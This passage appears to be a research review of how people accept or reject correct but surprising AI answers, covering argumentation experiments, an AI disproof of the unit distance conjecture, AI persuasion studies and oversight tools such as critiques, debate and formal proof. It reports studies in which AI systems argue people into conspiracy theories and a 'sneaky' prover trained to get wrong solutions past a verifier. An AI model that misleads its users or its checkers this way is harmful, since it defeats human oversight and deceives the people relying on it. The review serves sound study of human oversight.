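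Overconfidence is a less defensible reason for rejecting the system's verdicts. People who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts (correlation 0.34), although earlier research found that laypeople do no better than chance at telling lies from truths. However, they rated themselves after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly because they had disagreed with the system so often. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct judgments, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

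In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Highly confident responses changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less likely than moderately confident ones to make them change sides. Surprisingly many judgments went against the AI's position, often because the participant had misunderstood which side the AI was on. Some people who appear to reject a correct answer may therefore think they are agreeing with it.

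## What brings people to accept a correct but surprising answer

Most people believe that the Earth moves around the Sun, although they see the Sun move and can't feel the Earth moving. They learned it from teachers and rarely worked it out themselves. But the first people who defended the idea were a small minority without much prestige, so something other than majority opinion or authority must have persuaded others. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested whether argument can spread such beliefs, and compared its effect with that of a majority and of an authority.

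### Two puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used two well-known puzzles. In the first, a bat and a ball cost a dollar and ten cents together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer ten cents. But then the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together 120. If the ball costs $b$ cents, the bat costs $b + 100$, so

$$b + (b + 100) = 110, \qquad 2b = 10, \qquad b = 5.$$

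In the other puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes in both cases:

| Linda | Married person | Unmarried person they are looking at |
|---|---|---|
| Married | Linda | John |
| Not married | Paul | Linda |

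Anyone can check these solutions in a few lines, yet people who give the wrong answers tend to be very sure of them.

### Talking and looking

In the first experiment, 226 psychology students in Lyon tried both puzzles in 12 groups of 11 to 25. They worked alone at first, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then once a minute. After five answers, students in six of the groups could discuss the puzzle with their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

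Discussion spread the right answer quickly. In Claidière and colleagues' statistical model of the results, each minute of discussion multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 on both puzzles. At that rate, if one student in five were right at the start, about 96% would be right after five minutes, because the odds would rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times 2.5^5 \approx 24$.

Seeing other people's answers without discussing them did not help students further. On the Paul-and-Linda puzzle, the odds of a correct answer hardly changed. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, they rose by about 16% a minute, which could be chance, compared with about 40% a minute while the same students worked alone. Some slowdown is natural, since students who could solve the puzzle alone had probably already done so.

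The right answer spread from 2 students out of 14 in one group and from 3 out of 24 in another, even though students with wrong answers most often rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. The experimenters had asked for a consensus, but pressure to agree should have favoured the majority, which was usually wrong.

In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start, and everyone was still wrong at the end. One group is little evidence, but the result fits the idea that people are better at judging answers than finding them. The students could recognise the right answer when a neighbour explained it, though most hadn't found it themselves. An AI system could in principle take the neighbour's place by supplying the answer.

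### A written argument

Newspaper readers can't question the writer, and chatbot users often don't bother to question the chatbot. Claidière and colleagues therefore tested the effect of a single written argument. They gave the Paul-and-Linda puzzle to 295 people recruited online, let them answer, and then showed them the right answer with an argument written by an earlier participant. Half read a complete argument, which covered both the case where Linda is married and the case where she isn't. The others read an incomplete one, such as a statement, without explanation, that Linda's marital status doesn't matter.

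Among people who had started with the intuitive wrong answer, 49.6% switched to the right one after seeing the complete argument, compared with 22.2% after seeing the incomplete one. Both groups saw the same answer from the same kind of source, so the difference must come from the reasoning. Still, about half the people shown the complete proof didn't accept it, though it was only a few lines long. They earned 50 cents for taking part, and some may hardly have read it.

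Many people who changed their minds could also explain why. Of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one, so they had worked out the missing steps. The share was about the same among those who had read a complete argument (39 of 59).

A correct answer spreads further if the people who accept it can persuade others. In another experiment, 423 people formed chains of eight generations, each reading arguments that people in the previous generation had written after changing their minds. The arguments were about as persuasive at the end of the chains as at the start. However, the researchers passed on only complete arguments, whereas in ordinary life muddled ones would circulate too.

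Claidière and colleagues also built a simple model of how far such an answer could spread. In each generation, 10% of people find the correct argument alone. Everyone else reads $N$ arguments from the previous generation and, if at least one is correct, adopts it with probability $e$. The share $p$ of people with the correct argument settles where

$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,e\,\bigl[1 - (1-p)^N\bigr].$$

In the experiment with complete and incomplete arguments, 32.8% of the people who started out wrong and read a complete argument could then write one themselves. With $e = 0.328$ in the model, the share of people who accept the answer settles at about 14% if everyone reads one argument, and can't exceed about 40% however many they read. The model is pessimistic in assuming that reading several correct arguments makes no one more likely to accept the answer than reading one. But it suggests that even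 a short, correct proof may leave most people unpersuaded if they can only read it.

### Majorities and authorities

In another experiment, people who had answered the Paul-and-Linda puzzle were told how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered it. Some were told that 45 had chosen the right answer, and others that only 5 had. Half the participants also saw one argument for each side.

| What people saw | Share who moved from the intuitive wrong answer to the right one |
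|---|---|
| Majority for the right answer, no arguments | 0% |
| Majority for the wrong answer, no arguments | 0% |
| Majority for the right answer, arguments for both sides | 62% |
| Majority for the wrong answer, arguments for both sides | 47% |

Without an argument, nobody changed their mind, even when 90% of a group disagreed with them. But only about 30 people who started out wrong saw a majority for the right answer without an argument, so the true rate of changing their minds could be as high as 10%. With samples this small, the difference between 62% and 47% could also be chance, so a majority may still make an argument somewhat more persuasive.

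Authority had more effect. When the experimenters told people which answer was correct, 39% of those who had started out wrong accepted it. The rest, a majority, did not take the experimenters' word, perhaps because they suspected a trick or felt certain of their own reasoning. When the experimenters also gave a complete argument, 78% accepted the answer.

Answers that people accepted on authority did not spread easily to others. Only 7 of the 22 people who had deferred to the experimenters could then write a complete argument for the answer, and none of them mentioned that the experimenters had confirmed it. Claidière and colleagues also wrote an argument that cited this confirmation ("The experimenters told us that was the right answer") and presented it to new people as another participant's. It changed the minds of 4 out of 28.

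An AI system's unexplained verdict is like the experimenters' bare announcement, except that users may trust the system less. In the study by Loconte and colleagues, people often overruled the accurate lie detector, which gave its verdicts without reasons. Nobody has tested whether reasons would have helped there, and reasons for calling a statement a lie are hard to check.

### Demonstrability

The two puzzles are unusual because the person who has the right answer can show that it is right. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called this property *demonstrability* and gave four conditions for it:

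1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a right solution when someone proposes one.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to explain it to the others.

To accept a correct but surprising answer, people must share the premises of the argument for it and be able to follow the steps. When both conditions hold, one person with the right answer typically persuades a small group. Claidière and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened even when everyone else in the group disagreed with that person and was more confident.

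Whether an AI output meets these conditions depends on who receives it as well as on the output:

| AI output | Do people agree on what counts as right? | Do they have the information? | Can they follow the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to the Paul-and-Linda puzzle | Yes | Yes | Most adults can |
| An input on which a program crashes | Yes | Yes, by running it | Most programmers can |
| A long proof in a specialist field | Yes | Yes | Only specialists can |
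| An unexplained verdict that a statement is a lie | Yes | No | There are no steps |
| A medical claim that rests on unpublished data | Mostly | No | Perhaps |
| Advice on which policy to adopt | Often not | Partly | Partly |

An answer that fails these conditions can still be right, and people can still have good reason to believe it because they trust its source, for example if the system has a good record on similar questions. But if a reader starts with a strong belief that the answer is wrong, that record must be very good to overcome the belief, as the likelihood-ratio example showed.

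The Monty Hall problem seems to be an exception, because many readers rejected vos Savant's correct answer. But those readers didn't fully share her premises, since the published question left out the rule that the host must always open a losing door. They also objected by letter, so nobody could answer them on the spot.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept an AI system's surprising answer to a problem many of them had thought about for years.

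The problem is to place dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid of $n$ dots makes about $2n$ pairs, because most dots have four neighbours one inch away and each pair involves two dots.

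A finer grid does better. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot in the interior has 12 others exactly one inch away. Four of them are five steps along its row or column. The other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. A large grid of this kind makes about $6n$ pairs. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that well-chosen spacings give about

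$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so this is only slightly more than a fixed multiple of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 must always shrink to zero.

Mathematicians had decent reasons to believe Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Nobody had substantially improved on his grids in almost 80 years, and researchers had shown that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. But the best proven upper limit, about $n^{4/3}$ pairs, was well above the one he conjectured, so he could still have been wrong.

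On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements make at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Nobody could have tested this result by drawing dots, so it had to be proved. If $C$ were 1, for example, the term in Erdős's exponent would fall below 0.014 only when $n$ had more than $10^{30}$ digits.

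### Who checked the proof

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and their personal reactions to it. Part of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose a pattern has 1,000 dots in its inner region, and 50 different one-inch moves each take any inner dot to another dot of the pattern. That makes 50,000 moves. Each pair of dots accounts for at most two of them, one in each direction, so at least 25,000 pairs are one inch apart.

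The hard part is showing that patterns with enough such moves exist. Erdős's grids correspond to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and the model replaced that system with a series of increasingly complicated ones. Following this step takes a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory.

OpenAI's researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory behind these number systems. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Much of the proof combined results that number theorists already knew, which left less to check. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks that checking went relatively smoothly because the complete argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

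Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He still calls it a milestone and would have recommended a human-written version to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. The proof was only partly demonstrable to him, so he relied on colleagues who could follow all of it. He had far better grounds for trusting them than the people who heard second-hand that the experimenters had confirmed an answer, because he knew who the checkers were and could read their account.

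### How the mathematicians reacted

The reactions in Alon and colleagues show surprise but little resistance to the answer. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, calls the answer surprising and the construction elegant. In April, Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, and he hadn't expected an AI system to solve any of them within a month.

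Gowers first misunderstood the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether AI would soon make mathematicians unnecessary, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. He had expected a proof to require a major new idea, whereas a system might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, so the surprising answer left him less alarmed about what AI could do.

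OpenAI had approached the people who wrote these accounts, and they wrote them after the checking, so the accounts can't show how many mathematicians would have dismissed the claim in an unsolicited email. The people best placed to check the proof also had little attachment to the conjecture. Litt knew little of its history, and Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem. The case is therefore a weaker test of whether proof can overcome belief than if specialists in the conjecture had done all the checking.

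People's belief in the conjecture seems to have hindered them more in finding the counterexample than in accepting it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Wood thinks the experts who studied the model's solution would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one.

That may be too optimistic. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and failed, and Sawin explains why an expert might give up. Using a more complicated but fixed number system gives only the same growth as Erdős's grids, so there is no hint that a series of them would do better. (Wood's claim is also hard to test, because everyone now knows the answer.)

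Alon and colleagues explain that people used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the model's written proof. According to Scientific American, the outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Both edits probably made the proof easier to accept, because a mathematician who received the raw output might have stopped reading. Neither affects whether the proof is valid.

Wood also points out that one can't tell from this success how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians aren't prepared enough for this.

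### Move 37

People can also accept a surprising answer without a demonstration. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally play closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many players came to admire the move.

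But nobody could prove whether the move was good. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, so nobody can follow every continuation, and AlphaGo gave no argument that a player could check. Its win was only weak evidence that the move was good. If AlphaGo had a 90% chance of winning after a good move there and a 75% chance after a poor one, a win would be only 1.2 times as likely after the good move.

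AlphaGo's odd moves weren't reliably good ones either. In the fourth game, it played several odd moves after an unexpected move by Lee. Those moves were mistakes, and it lost. A spectator who had learned from move 37 in the second game to trust every odd move would have been wrong about them.

Players now have better evidence, because they can use stronger programs to evaluate the position. These evaluations are still estimates, which players have to trust based on the programs' record. By contrast, a number theorist who had never heard of OpenAI could check the steps of the unit distance proof and reach the same conclusion.

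### Persuasive arguments for false claims

Skilful arguments might make people accept surprising falsehoods as well as surprising truths, and AI systems are very good at producing arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again.

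The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win cash prizes. They shifted people's attitudes 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

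The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as they did. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI probably persuades by supplying more information. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

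Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. However, the persuasive effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

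These conversations were about policies, on which reasonable people disagree, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily an error. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued for or against it. A separate AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

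| Version of GPT-4o | Average change when arguing for the theory | Average change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the AI was not told to be accurate, it was about as good at persuading people to believe a theory as to doubt it. Being persuaded by such a conversation is therefore almost no evidence of whether the theory is true. In the first experiment, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. The truth still had some advantage, since 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theories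 less than they had at the start.

The Paul-and-Linda puzzle gives readers all the facts, so an argument for the wrong answer must contain a faulty step that a careful reader can find. In a conversation about a conspiracy theory, the AI supplies most of the facts. Its argument may be valid at every step and still rest on an invented document, which the reader can't detect without looking it up.

Length also affects persuasion and proof differently. Extra claims gave the AI more chances to persuade, and one false claim among 37 did little to weaken its case. In a proof, a single false step can invalidate the result, and every extra step gives the checker more work.

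Whether readers can check an argument depends on what they know. A number theorist can check the unit distance proof, but someone who can't follow the algebra sees only a series of confident claims, much as they would in a fluent false proof. Even on simple logic problems, many people in the study by Trouche and colleagues missed a faulty step.

The results of telling the AI to use only accurate arguments support this explanation. The instruction reduced the share of clearly false claims in arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. The AI became almost two-thirds less persuasive when promoting the theories, while its persuasiveness when arguing against them hardly changed. The 4.6-point effect that remained in favor of the theories may come from the remaining false claims or from a one-sided choice of true ones.

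## Tools that help people check what they could not produce

Someone who can't judge an answer directly may still be able to judge something simpler that bears on it, such as whether a quotation is genuine or whether a program crashes on a particular input. Researchers have developed several tools that replace the hard judgment with easier ones:

| Tool | What the person receives | What the person still has to judge |
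|---|---|---|
| Critique | A list of possible flaws | Whether each flaw is real, and whether the list misses any |
| Explanation | Reasons for the answer | Whether the reasons establish the answer |
| Debate | Arguments from two opposing sides | Which side is right |
| Training for checkable answers | An answer in steps that are easy to follow | Every step, but with less effort |
| Formal proof | A proof that software has checked | Whether the formal statement says what was meant, and which results it assumes |

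Few experiments report whether a tool reduces false rejection as well as false acceptance.

### Critiques

Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, so a model that suggests possible flaws should help people find more of them. To test this, Saunders and colleagues gave people a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. In some cases, people also received eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

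People may also adopt wrong criticisms. The team therefore had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and later judge whether other people's criticisms of it were valid. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without). But people made more criticisms when they had help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

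Help also led people to find fault with more of the model's own summaries: 78%, compared with 54% when they worked alone. The team had no independent record of which of these summaries were flawed, so we can't tell how many good ones people found fault with.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, so the team knew of at least one error in each. The contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an AI critic had missed at least once in three tries, which should have made the test harder for CriticGPT. It still caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes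 on a program.

CriticGPT's reviews also included bugs that didn't exist. Longer reviews were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain an invented one or a trivial complaint. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews removed some of these false alarms and were about as thorough as CriticGPT. They were more thorough than people who worked alone, but still reported more false alarms.

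These tests used programs with known bugs, so they can't show how often an invented bug would lead someone to reject a working program. A further experiment gives a hint. The team ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly to questions that had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. They therefore didn't simply accept what the critic wrote. (Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time, but this isn't a fair comparison, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out.)

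Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Newer critics probably find more flaws, but people still have to judge their output. *EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts judge three AI agents' ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.13 and a strong lean towards accepting the AI's rating ($c \approx 0.72$). They also revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after a wrong one (21%). Anyone looking only at their final ratings would therefore have missed much of what they had noticed.

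### Evidence without a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having them check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help make people defer in this way. People recruited online checked individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Everyone could search the web, and some also saw parts of the output of an AI fact-checker that searched for sources, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

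The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Without help, people were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When they saw its search results and selected quotes, but not its reasoning or verdict, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%. (The smaller rise could be chance.)

When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, they correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the fact-checker had got right. But they did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. If the AI draws the wrong conclusion from genuine quotes, the quotes can still help people, but the verdict can only mislead them.

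Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the fact-checker was right, not by whether the sentence was true. The fact-checker could be wrong by marking a true sentence as false or a false one as true, so the results don't show whether the quotes reduced acceptance of false sentences, rejection of true ones, or both.

People were most useful when they checked only the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was unsure. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an average person. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of unaided people decided the 280 uncertain sentences, and to 91.3% when the voters had seen the quotes.

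Practice may explain part of the last gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when more participants had experience, votes from unaided people brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. The quotes no longer helped significantly on the uncertain sentences, and people who saw the full output, including the verdict and a confidence score, did worse than unaided people.

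*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared relevant passages and AI explanations as aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Both made people faster without making them less accurate. Compared with having only the document, people relied on the AI more when given explanations and less when given passages. One possible reason for the lower reliance, offered in the paper as speculation, is that people preferred to reject answers that the passages didn't fully confirm. If so, passages could lead people to reject more correct answers when the supporting evidence is spread across a long document.

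### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system answers that there is a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path and confirm it, as with the correct guest list in the earlier puzzle. If the system instead describes how it reached its answer, the person has to trust it or solve the maze.

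Fok and Weld support this argument with 29 results from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where Fok and Weld considered the AI's explanation verifiable, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

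This evidence is weaker than the clean split suggests, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Several of the failures involved predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody can confirm in advance, whatever explanation they are given.

A bad explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer. If the system draws a path through a wall, its explanation is wrong, but it may still be right that the maze has a way out. Fok and Weld mention this danger, and add that people who avoid it still have to solve the problem from scratch.

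*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who mostly couldn't verify the answers. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it had produced before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table gives the mistakes and sensitivities implied by the study's accuracy figures.

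| What people saw | False acceptance | False rejection | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53% | 39% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 52% | 35% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 25% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 55% | 24% | 0.58 |

Seeing an argument for the answer led people to accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Seeing arguments for and against it noticeably reduced how often they rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones.

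Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support "only". People who saw the full reasoning trace judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%) and had a slightly higher $d'$. The clearer difference is that the trace made people readier to accept any answer, raising $c$ from about 0.18 to 0.42, while arguments for and against left it almost unchanged at 0.19. The groups were also small, about 25 people each, so even the increase from 53.8% correct with the answer alone to 60.4% could be chance.

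If the benefits are real, explanations helped people who couldn't verify the answers, so Fok and Weld's rule is too strict. But the benefits were modest, and people accepted nearly half the wrong answers even when they were given arguments for and against.

Explanations may also add little when people can already work out the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students who had passed a qualifying mathematics test judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference could easily be due to chance.

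The format of an explanation may also affect how easily people can verify it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared three interactive formats with an ordinary written chain of reasoning and found that people checked the interactive ones faster and more accurately.

### What this asks of interpretability

Interpretability research studies how models reach their outputs and aims for *faithful* explanations, which describe what the model really did. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability, which is whether the explanation lets a person check the answer. If a model solves a maze by a method nobody understands and then draws the path, a person can check the answer by following the drawing, even though it doesn't explain the method. A complete list of the numbers inside the model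 would be faithful but wouldn't help someone trying to get through the maze.

Interpretability can help a person judge a single output only if it turns up something the person can check. For example, if a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and an explanation highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor can see that something is wrong. The doctor should then look at the scan again, because the patient may have cancer even if the model's reason was bad. But obviously wrong reasons are rare, according to Fok and Weld. More often, a model makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible.

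Faithfulness matters much more to a developer who wants to know whether the model will work on scans from another hospital. It also matters for questions about the model itself, such as whether it is strategically deceiving its users, because a plausible but false account of its motives would be useless.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge would then only need to follow the dispute, which might come down to one small point, such as whether a quotation supports a claim.

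The best-known tests use questions about stories that the judges haven't read. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had human debaters who could read the story argue for two different answers, one right and one wrong. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct in half the cases, judges chose the right answer only 74% of the time, even though these exchanges were longer.

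In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, versus 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. This gap exaggerates the benefit of debate itself, because the debates also gave judges quotations from the story. Michael's comparison is fairer in this respect, since the single expert could quote the story too. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging, because one might have expected persuasive skill to help liars most.

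Other results are less favourable. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about stories. Jain and colleagues also tested a one-turn debate, with one argument that a sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. People who saw the debate did no better or worse than people without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the search results and quotes.

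This was a weak version of debate, because neither side could answer the other and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained their model to argue both sides. The two cases together were also twice as long as any other form of help, so people may have ignored them. But people in this experiment could search the web, as many users can, while the judges in the story experiments had no other way to learn what was in the text. Debate may help mainly when the debaters have information that the judge can't get.

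These story experiments can't separate false acceptance from false rejection, because a judge who accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one. In principle, debate should help with false rejection, because one debater always defends the right answer, even when it is surprising. False rejection fell from 39% to 32% in the study by Palod and colleagues, where the arguments for and against resemble a one-turn debate. Open-ended questions are harder, since both debaters may be wrong.

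### Training for checkable answers

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the *prover*, to write solutions in two roles. They rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

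The team reasoned that a small model, like a person in a hurry, can only follow a clear argument. They tested this on people with limited time, who became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the prover's training went on, even though the prover was never trained on their judgments. When the team instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as before.

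People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, which were wrong by design, so they must have accepted more of them. Their improvement on the helpful solutions means fewer false rejections, to the extent that those solutions were correct. The method seems to reduce false rejection when a model is in the helpful role, but it also produces a model that is better at causing false acceptance. A developer would have to be sure which role the model was in.

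To give the rewards, Kirchner and colleagues also needed to know the right answers. This is easy for school mathematics but much harder for questions that nobody can yet answer, where checkable solutions would be most useful.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make answers easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues followed two small models through their training and had other AI models judge the answers. One model became much more accurate on school mathematics, but after it was trained on preferences, the judges were worse at recognising its wrong answers. The judges did better when they were given new information, such as the results of a fact-check or inconsistencies between several attempts at the same mathematics problem, but not when the explanations were rewritten in a different style. This part of the study used AI judges, so the benefit to people is still uncertain.

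### Formal proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can check every step of a proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. *Automation and Validation* points out that a wrong proof could pass only if it happened to exploit an unknown error in the software, which is very unlikely because so many people have worked on these systems. Mathematicians are far more likely to have proved a different statement from the one they intended.

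Once Lean has accepted a proof, the person checking can skip it and read only the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of results the proof assumes. No software can confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original sentence in ordinary language. Suppose someone translates the unit distance problem into Lean but forgets to require that the $n$ dots are in different places. Half the dots could sit on one point and the other half on a point one inch away, which makes $n^2/4$ pairs that are one inch apart. Lean would then accept a one-line "disproof" of Erdős's conjecture.

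In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) translated OpenAI's disproof into Lean with Theo, a system that runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Their 14,831-line version assumes two earlier results that OpenAI's paper cites, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich, and proves everything else. The team compared both assumptions by hand with the original publications. Another system, Aleph Prover, produced a separate version of about 33,000 lines that assumes the same two results.

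Anyone relying on this disproof therefore has to judge whether the main statement is faithful, whether the two assumed results are true, and whether the Lean version states those results correctly. This is much less work than following the whole argument, but it still requires knowing the field and being able to read Lean.

Theo has several ways to find bad translations. It turns the Lean code back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. When it defines a new concept, it also tries to prove simple facts that should hold for it, since a failure may mean the definition is wrong. AI models carry out these checks and may misread the original in the same way each time, so the team also had human experts check the statements.

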